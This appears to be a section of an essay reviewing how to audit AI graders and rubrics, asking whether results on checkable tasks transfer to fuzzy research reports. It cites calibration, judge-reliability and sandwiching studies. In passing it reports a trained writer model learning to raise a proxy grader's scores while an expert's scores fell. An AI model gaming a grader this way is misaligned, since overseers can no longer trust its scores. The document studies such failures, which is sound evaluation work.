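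The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed with Collins in Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, which he co-wrote. The encyclopedia entry argues that calibration was only one of several good reasons physicists had to reject Weber's result. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs. Weber said that the real waves might be longer than expected and that his method of analysis was better at finding them, so the critics tried his method on their data and still found nothing. They also searched specifically for long pulses. Weber's method couldn't detect the calibration pulses, and a programming error had produced some of his apparent signals. He had also reported matching signals from two detectors when the recordings were actually four hours apart.

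Franklin considers the gravitational-wave dispute unusual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, most experiments use a substitute signal that is clearly adequate, and when its adequacy is unclear, physicists work hard to establish it. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

When a team audits a grader, the programs are the substitute signal and the reports are the real one. Collins's objection is that success on programs shows only that the grader works on programs. Franklin's reply is that the team can give reasons to think programs and reports are alike and can rule out particular differences, as Weber's critics did when they searched for long pulses. I find no general reason why such arguments must fail for graders, but the team has less to base them on.

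Physical theory describes how a pulse and a wave each shake a metal bar, but there is no comparable theory of how a language model's handling of programs relates to its handling of reports.

The choice of substitute signal also affects how people use the result. Collins argues that when calibration helps to close a dispute, it does so by limiting how people can interpret the evidence. Once Weber accepted the pulses as a fair test, he could no longer easily explain away a poor result. A team can get the same benefit by agreeing, before the audit, on which checkable tasks resemble the reports and what result would count against the new standard. The agreement prevents excuses afterwards, but everyone could still be wrong that the tasks resemble the reports.

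### The dispute over automated alignment research

AI researchers disagree about this inference mainly because they hope to use AI agents for alignment research, much of which is fuzzy. In his January essay, Leike argues that people can make enough of the work measurable. For example, researchers can score methods for supervising a strong model with a weaker one by the share of the performance gap they close. Where no such measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until models find it hard to exploit. He also thinks the goal is more modest than aligning a superintelligence directly, since people need only build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as they are, whose work they will be able to read and understand.

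A commenter on the essay objected that closely related models would make the same subtle errors, with no independent researchers to catch them. Work that seems checkable also involves fuzzy judgement, since an agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to report. The commenter added that human examples currently connect checkable work to good judgement, as when mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language, and that this connection will weaken as models go beyond what people can do.

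Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and so be able to notice and correct such errors. He thought most of the small judgement calls matter little, but conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points. He argued that at human level, developers can collect examples from alignment researchers doing the work, so models don't have to generalise very far. He said it was unclear how to go much beyond that level.

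Bowkis and colleagues (May 2026) are less hopeful. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does well on the proxy may have learned what makes models behave as they do, or only how those particular tests turn out. Researchers can't directly measure which it has learned without evaluating the true task.

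They see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to evaluate the true task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Neither is available yet for the hardest cases. They worry less about the change from training to deployment, because developers can continue training a model on the work it does after deployment.

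The argument is about training agents, but it applies equally to choosing a standard. It rules out measuring the gain on reports directly, but still allows indirect evidence, such as a contrastive test or a good explanation of why the new standard does better. Someone must still judge how relevant that evidence is.

Some fuzzy tasks can be measured directly, but only late. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the Institute's alignment team, points out that a company can eventually judge a vague piece of work by its effect on profits, and an AI developer can judge a research idea by whether it improves benchmark scores. Alignment research may have no test that is both direct and safe, because the most direct one would be to deploy a dangerous system and see what happens. The note leaves open to what extent work that looks good on measurable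 goals contributes to goals that are hard to measure, and whether AI systems will change gradually or suddenly. A commenter replied that progress has so far been continuous, and if that continues, people could test a standard at each small step instead of relying on one large leap.

Carlsmith divides research into three broad kinds according to how people evaluate it, which helps in judging how far a result from checkable tasks has to generalize. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, a single number improves or doesn't. Normal empirical science requires more judgement, for example about whether an experiment was well conducted, but further experiments can expose mistakes. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating empirical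 science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research.

On this view, an audit on programs should be more informative about reports on experiments than about arguments over what a superintelligence would want. Later experiments can also confirm or contradict some of the reports. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research for the same reason. He expects it to help with conceptual alignment research by testing methods of supervision and improving tools for examining models' internals. But he acknowledges that experiments on supervision are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where researchers have little ground truth to compare with.

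Much of the disagreement depends on how well people can judge the fuzzy work itself. If experts can find most of the errors in a report, as Leike expects at human level, they can review the reports on which the old and new standards differ, and the audit on programs is only supporting evidence. If their judgement is systematically flawed, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the review will have the same flaws. The team then relies much more on the audit, in the cases where it is hardest to show that the result carries over.

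### What a pass and a failure each show

One compromise is to treat a pass on checkable tasks as weak evidence and a failure as a serious warning. Physicists often treat instruments this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002 edition) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which should reproduce the known pattern of light from hydrogen. Success strengthens confidence in its other measurements, and failure gives good reason to question them.

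Whether a failure tells more than a pass depends on how often good and bad standards pass. Suppose the team initially thinks it equally likely that the new standard is a refinement or a corruption for reports. Suppose also that 90 per cent of such refinements pass the audit on programs, and so do 70 per cent of the corruptions, because many faults in judging reports don't affect programs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of refinement after a pass is

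(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The pass moves the team's belief by 6 points and the failure moves it by 25. Failures are also rarer, since 80 per cent of the revisions pass. These pass rates are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Other rates give different results:

| Refinements that pass | Corruptions that pass | Probability of refinement after a pass | After a failure |
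|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

In the third row, the audit is so demanding that most refinements fail it, and a pass is more informative than a failure. Starting from even odds, a failure is more informative if the two pass rates add up to more than 100 per cent, and a pass is more informative if they add up to less. The asymmetry therefore comes from using an easy audit and isn't a general rule about evidence.

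The last row shows what might happen if faulty labels caused more refinements to fail. A failure would then hardly lower the team's confidence. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine described the underlying difficulty. A prediction depends on background assumptions as well as on the theory under test, so its failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. A new standard may fail because it is worse, because the labels are wrong, or because it gives up some accuracy on programs to do better on reports.

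Repeated passes can strengthen the evidence that a changed standard is a refinement, but only if the passes are independent. If refinements pass 90 per cent of the time and corruptions 70 per cent, five independent passes would raise the probability of refinement from 0.50 to 0.78, and 12 would raise it above 0.95. Twelve sets of programs wouldn't be enough, because a corruption that affects only reports would probably pass all of them. Audits on proofs, forecasts and factual claims would be less likely to all miss the same fault.

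A pass also means less if the team keeps adjusting the standard until it passes. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo faced a similar problem when looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges, which contradicted decades of earlier measurements. After he moved two metal plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and he reported finding no fractional charges. The encyclopedia entry argues that he was right not to trust the apparatus until it reproduced known results. But an adjustment that makes an instrument agree with known results could also make it miss unexpected ones. If a team revises its rubric until the rubric does well on programs, nearly every revision the team keeps will pass, including those that make the rubric worse at grading reports.

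## Measured transfer between domains and stand-ins for ground truth

The reports have no labels, but researchers can try the same kind of inference they would make from programs to reports on two domains that both have labels. They set aside the labels in one domain, use the other domain to predict how well a grader will do on the first, and then check the prediction against the labels they set aside. If such predictions often fail, researchers have less reason to trust a prediction from programs to reports.

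### Corrections learned in another domain

The largest test of this kind, by Afrin and Shihab, concerns calibration. A grader reads a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and states the probability that the model's answer is right. These probabilities are often inaccurate, so a team might use labelled answers to fit a formula that improves them. Afrin and Shihab checked whether a formula fitted in one domain still works in another.

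The eight domains cover mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summaries, programs, and questions designed to draw out false answers. Twelve of the 13 graders are open models with between 1.1 and 9.2 billion parameters, and the other is Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each grader, a formula fitted in one domain is applied in each of the other seven, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 transfers per grader and 728 in all. Eight of the graders also graded answers from a second model, which brings the total to 1,176.

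The simplest formula, temperature scaling, works on the odds of the stated probability *s*:

corrected odds = (s / (1 − s))^(1/T)

With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The formula makes a grader more or less confident without moving all its probabilities in the same direction. Platt scaling adds a second number that can raise or lower them all. The table gives results for the eight smaller graders on answers from the first model. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

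| Formula | Source of the labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 answers in one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 answers in one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 168 answers in seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

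Sixteen labels from the new domain did slightly better than 168 from elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9 and 34 per cent, but those two rows differ in both the formula and the source of the labels. When both use temperature scaling, the figures are 9 and 13 per cent, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. Platt scaling probably transfers worse because it also learns how often answers are right in the old domain. In a fifth of the fits to another domain, it gave every answer nearly the same probability, whatever the grader's score.

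Borrowed corrections did more harm to better graders. A borrowed Platt correction worsened 55 per cent of transfers for the four larger open models, which started with an average Brier score of 0.299, compared with 0.414 for the smaller ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the borrowed correction worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted to 16 local answers improved it by the same amount. A single strong model can't establish a trend, but borrowed corrections plausibly help graders less, and harm them more, when they are already well calibrated.

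The difference between the two domains' shares of right answers was a weak predictor of how the Brier score changed after Platt scaling. Across the main transfers, the correlation was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55), and on answers from the second model it was 0.09. The correlation would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if Afrin and Shihab had used the same labels to measure both the difference and the change in the Brier score.

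The weak correlation isn't surprising, because two domains can have the same share of right answers while the grader's scores mean opposite things in them. Suppose a grader gives half the answers in each domain a 0.25 probability of being right and the other half 0.75. In one domain these probabilities are exactly right. In the other, the answers scored 0.25 are right three times in four and those scored 0.75 only one time in four, so every probability is off by 0.5, even though half the answers are right in both domains. The best predictor that Afrin and Shihab found was the grader's uncorrected Brier score on 16 answers from the new domain, which a team can calculate only if it has labels for those answers.

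Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions. In one test, the grader accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained. A Platt correction fitted to other domains cut the share of answers the grader accepted from 74 to 37 per cent and raised the average penalty for its decisions from 0.507 to 0.728 on the researchers' scale.

The 1,176 transfers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same graders and questions. Each domain has only 40 questions, and 24 of them test each correction. Very small models wrote all the answers, and most of the graders are small too. The labels for summaries are especially doubtful, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model decided the 65 per cent that a word-overlap rule left unsettled. The graders also saw a reference answer, which a fuzzy task would not provide. The experiment concerns individual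 graders' probabilities, so it can't show whether a standard that beats another in one domain also beats it in a different domain.

### The limits of unlabelled answers

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a domain without labels unless it makes some assumption about that domain. Suppose every answer in the new domain looks the same to the grader. In one possible world a quarter of these answers are right, and in another three quarters are. The unlabelled answers are identical in both worlds, so any method must state the same probability *q* in both. Its errors are then

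|q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|,

which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Stating 0.5 limits the error to 1/4 in either world, and no method can do better. Extra labels from the old domain don't help, because they are also the same in both worlds. The proof leaves open how often transfer fails in practice. It establishes that success always depends on a link between the domains that the data cannot confirm.

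The two domains could be linked if answers with the same features are equally likely to be right in both. The weighted audit result in the transfer argument depends on this condition. Afrin and Shihab first tried this kind of weighting on artificial data that met the condition. Weighting lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as with the true weights (0.257). In a second artificial case, they reversed the relation between scores and correctness, and weighting made no difference.

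The weights made no difference in the real transfers either, where the score was 0.362 with or without them. The researchers had described each question by the words it contained. In the typical transfer, a simple classifier could use those words to separate the two domains perfectly, so the old domain had almost no questions resembling those in the new one. A more abstract description, such as the number of steps in the reasoning, might reveal more overlap, but it would also make the condition less plausible.

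### Graders that follow a rule on one subject only

A ranking of graders should transfer more easily than exact probabilities, since the team needs to know only which grader is better. But even rankings can change within a single subject. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI graders on whether requests to a chatbot, or its responses, were safe. It used three datasets labelled by human annotators. The first has 779 examples in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the second has 194 English prompts that depend on recent slang or events, and the third is a sample of 1,000 from an existing benchmark.

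The researchers scored each grader by F1, which combines the share of unsafe items the grader flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The scores did not correlate significantly between any two datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst graders on the multilingual prompts but had the highest F1 on the recent slang. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

With 13 graders, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so a moderate one could have been missed. F1 also depends on strictness. A grader that flags too much could do well on a dataset with many unsafe prompts and badly on one with few, even if it separated safe from unsafe prompts equally well on both. Reporting discrimination and strictness separately would show how much each contributes to the reshuffling.

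Alloula and colleagues also revised the standard. One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a listed subject as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the new definitions should have changed over 15 per cent of the graders' verdicts, but they changed about 5 per cent. Removing the definition changed the graders' accuracy by at most about two points, so they seem to have relied mostly on what they had learned about safety in training.

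The same graders could follow an arbitrary rule when it had nothing to do with safety. Most correctly classified more than 95 per cent of a set of sports prompts when told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. They also did better when the researchers kept the revised safety rules but removed the word "safety" and asked them to choose category 1 or 2. Under the first revised definition, this change raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts) from 57.5 to 68.1 per cent.

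A team that tested a revised rubric on an easy, neutral subject could therefore conclude that its grader follows instructions, and then find that the grader ignores the revision where it conflicts with earlier training. The risk for the rubric on programs and reports is greatest if the new criteria for reports penalise something people usually reward, such as a confident tone.

### An update that helped five subjects and damaged a sixth

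Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing an old and a new standard in *VERA*, because they tested the same AI grader before and after an update. The grader, based on Qwen3-8B, had already trained on a large set of graded answers. They updated it in five rounds on 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where it had to choose the best of four responses.

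| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Precise instructions | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Focus | 76.9% | 84.5% |
| Ties | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Safety | 81.4% | 50.4% |

An audit on mathematics and factual accuracy would have classified the update as a refinement, which was correct for those subjects, but it would have missed the 31-point fall in safety accuracy. Averaging across subjects would have helped little, since the average fell only from 66.9 to 65.2 per cent. Edits to a rubric can likewise change verdicts outside a benchmark without reducing the rubric's agreement with it.

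Xu and colleagues traced much of the damage to questions where the best response was a refusal. The original grader was relatively good at judging these, but the updated one was relatively bad. The votes may be partly responsible, because a more conventional method of training on the same votes also lowered safety accuracy, though only to 76.1 per cent.

Training on a small amount of labelled data undid most of the damage. The researchers made 900 comparisons from 300 RewardBench 2 items, chosen at random from all subjects, and trained the grader on them for 24 more steps. Its accuracy on 180 safety questions not used in its training rose from 49.6 to 80.6 per cent. When they instead chose items on which the grader's reliability estimate had been most wrong, accuracy reached 86.9 per cent. The extra training slightly lowered the grader's agreement with human preferences on another benchmark,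 from 66.4 to 65.7 per cent with random items and to 65.2 per cent with chosen ones.

That reliability estimate is the paper's main invention, but it only partly transfers. It uses the grader's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading its input. For each verdict the grader can give, Xu and colleagues averaged the activations behind correct verdicts and subtracted the average behind incorrect ones. A new verdict scores highly if its activations point in the same direction as this difference. The table shows how well several signals separated correct from incorrect verdicts on five other benchmarks, measured by AUROC.

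| Benchmark | Signal fitted elsewhere | Signal fitted on the benchmark | Model's probability for its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Auto-J (human preferences) | 0.711 | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 0.616 | 0.633 | 0.623 |
| LLMBar (misleading answers to instructions) | 0.565 | 0.745 | 0.576 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
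| Average | 0.677 | 0.729 | 0.689 |

On the data used to develop it, the signal had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 for each verdict. It was still somewhat informative on all the other data, but on average it did slightly worse there than the probability the model already assigns to its verdict, which needs no fitting. Labels from the benchmark itself mattered most on LLMBar. The figures in the middle column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the result from the model's best-performing layer on each benchmark.

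### Experts in place of an answer key

The team has no labels of this kind for reports, but it may have access to people who judge reports well, and their verdicts can stand in for the truth. Less expert graders apply the old and new standards to the same reports, and the auditors check which standard produces verdicts closer to the experts'. AI-safety researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching.

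Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used it to study how a grader's standard holds up as the graded model learns. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project. In each case, a copy of the writing model served as the everyday grader, or proxy. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, served as the expert, writing detailed feedback and giving a score.

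The proxy's scores guided the training, and the researchers checked regularly whether the expert's scores were still rising. When those scores fell, they collected fresh feedback, used it to write new rubrics for the proxy, and resumed training. For comparison, they also trained the writers directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows the share of this gain that training with a proxy recovered.

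| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Using the expert's instructions, never revised | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric revised during training | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's full feedback | about 80–100% | 100% |

For stories, the first rubric helped, but later revisions added little. For plans, revised rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. Another possible reason is that Haiku and Opus, which come from the same developer, already share much of a standard.

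The researchers measured agreement by comparing how the proxy and the expert ranked different responses to the same prompt. After 350 steps of training on stories, they gathered new feedback and wrote new rubrics for the stories the model was now producing. These rubrics generally agreed with the expert less than the first ones had at the start. More targeted ways of choosing stories for feedback, such as picking those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, made no visible difference.

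The decline may partly come from the way they measured agreement. When the expert graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Suppose the stories written for one prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even a perfect proxy would then have a correlation with the expert's scores of only

√(10² / (10² + 4.5²)) ≈ 0.91.

If training made the stories more alike and halved that spread to 5 points, the figure would fall to 0.74, even though the proxy was still perfect. Auditors who compare agreement before and after a change should therefore report how much the answers vary, or have graders score the old answers again.

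Narrower variation can't be the whole explanation. In later rounds, the proxies with revised rubrics gave most stories nearly the highest score, so they no longer detected differences that the expert could still see. Fine-tuning the same small model on the expert's feedback worked much better, though it needed more feedback. The small model could evidently learn much of the expert's standard, but not from a written rubric alone.

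A proxy's agreement with the expert at one moment also only partly predicted the results of training. Among rubrics written in the same way, those with higher agreement usually led to better stories. In later rounds, however, the expert's scores for the stories sometimes fell even when the proxy agreed moderately with the expert. Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's numerical scores but not the written feedback. Each update sharply improved its agreement, but within 200 steps the writer had learned to raise the proxy's scores while the expert's declined.

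This experiment covers two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. The expert is also a model, so the results show how closely a weaker grader can follow a stronger one, not whether either recognises a good story. Human experts would be more convincing but expensive. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 graded answers to measure agreement cleanly, and if an expert takes half an hour to assess a report, that many would take 500 hours.

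Expert verdicts can stand in for the truth only where experts judge well. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, a changed standard could agree more with experts while becoming less accurate. Sandwiching therefore tests a standard on tasks somewhat easier than the tasks of most concern.

### Finished research that the model has not seen

A team can compare the old and new standards on past reports whose interpretations later work has confirmed or refuted. Graders apply both standards to the original reports, and auditors check which one favoured the interpretations that held up. Like an audit on resolved forecasts, this relies on later results instead of an expert's opinion, but it covers the kind of reasoning that the team wants to grade.

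The graders must not know the later result, which is difficult to guarantee. Alloula and colleagues ran into this problem with prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, which was close to the end of the graders' training data. Explaining the new terms raised the average F1 by 0.06, so the graders had lacked some of the knowledge. But a few did fairly well without any explanation, reaching an F1 of up to 0.67. The researchers suspect that these models had seen the terms in training or had used other clues in the prompt. Unpublished projects are therefore safer than published ones, though a report's tone or choice of details can still reveal the outcome.

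Later results can also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. A refutation by one small study would be a weak label. Projects that reach a clear result are also probably atypical, since people tend to abandon the confusing ones. A standard could do well on questions an experiment can settle and badly on questions that stay open because they are harder.

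### Answers with planted changes

A contrastive test provides another kind of label. Auditors deliberately make a report worse, so they know which version deserves the lower grade. Under a good standard, the worse version should get a lower grade, while harmless changes, such as a different sentence order, should not affect the grade.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied this idea to scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Suppose a study finds that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin. An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or keep it to one basin but say the method substantially and consistently improves forecasts. Other edits change only the length, style or layout. People decided which way each edit should move the verdict, and the researchers used models from three families to write the edits, check them and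 grade the results, so that no model graded its own work.

Chen and colleagues found that, across seven graders and four domains, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed them. All seven graders detected overly broad claims more often than overly certain ones, by an average of 12 percentage points.

A test that used only harmless edits would have given these graders excellent marks. It would give perfect marks to a grader that returned the same verdict on every report. A test that used only harmful edits would have the opposite weakness, because a grader that changed its verdict at random would appear alert. Auditors who compare two standards therefore need both rates:

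| Standard | Verdict changes after a harmful edit | Verdict changes after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 5% |
| New | 45% | 20% |

In this invented example, the new standard catches more of the planted faults, but it may just be less stable. Chen and colleagues address this problem by asking the grader for a score and setting the pass mark themselves. The auditors can adjust the pass marks until both standards change their verdicts after 5 per cent of the harmless edits, then compare how often each changes its verdict after the harmful ones. If the new standard still caught 45 per cent, it would be better at detecting these faults, but if it caught only 30 per cent, the apparent gain would have come from instability.

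Planted changes also avoid a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, in which good and bad answers often differ in surface features such as length. Chen and colleagues tested predictors that used only such features on five public sets of labels, and the predictors reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels. In one set, the builders had kept the preferred responses no longer than the others to stop graders from simply rewarding length. As a result, the shorter response was the preferred one in 59.7 per cent of pairs. A revised standard that favoured brevity would look like an improvement when tested on that set, but could easily do worse on reports that need detail.

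The method requires someone to judge which version is worse, which is usually easier than grading a whole report because the two versions differ in only one place. But the results apply to the planted faults, and real reports may fail in other ways. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that people would not. In their example, an AI agent writing a test for hidden goals names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the researchers are looking for. An auditor who plants typical human errors, such as an exaggerated conclusion, would not find out whether a standard catches that kind of mistake. Auditors can reduce the gap by planting errors that reviewers have found in real AI-written reports, though this leaves out any errors those reviewers missed.
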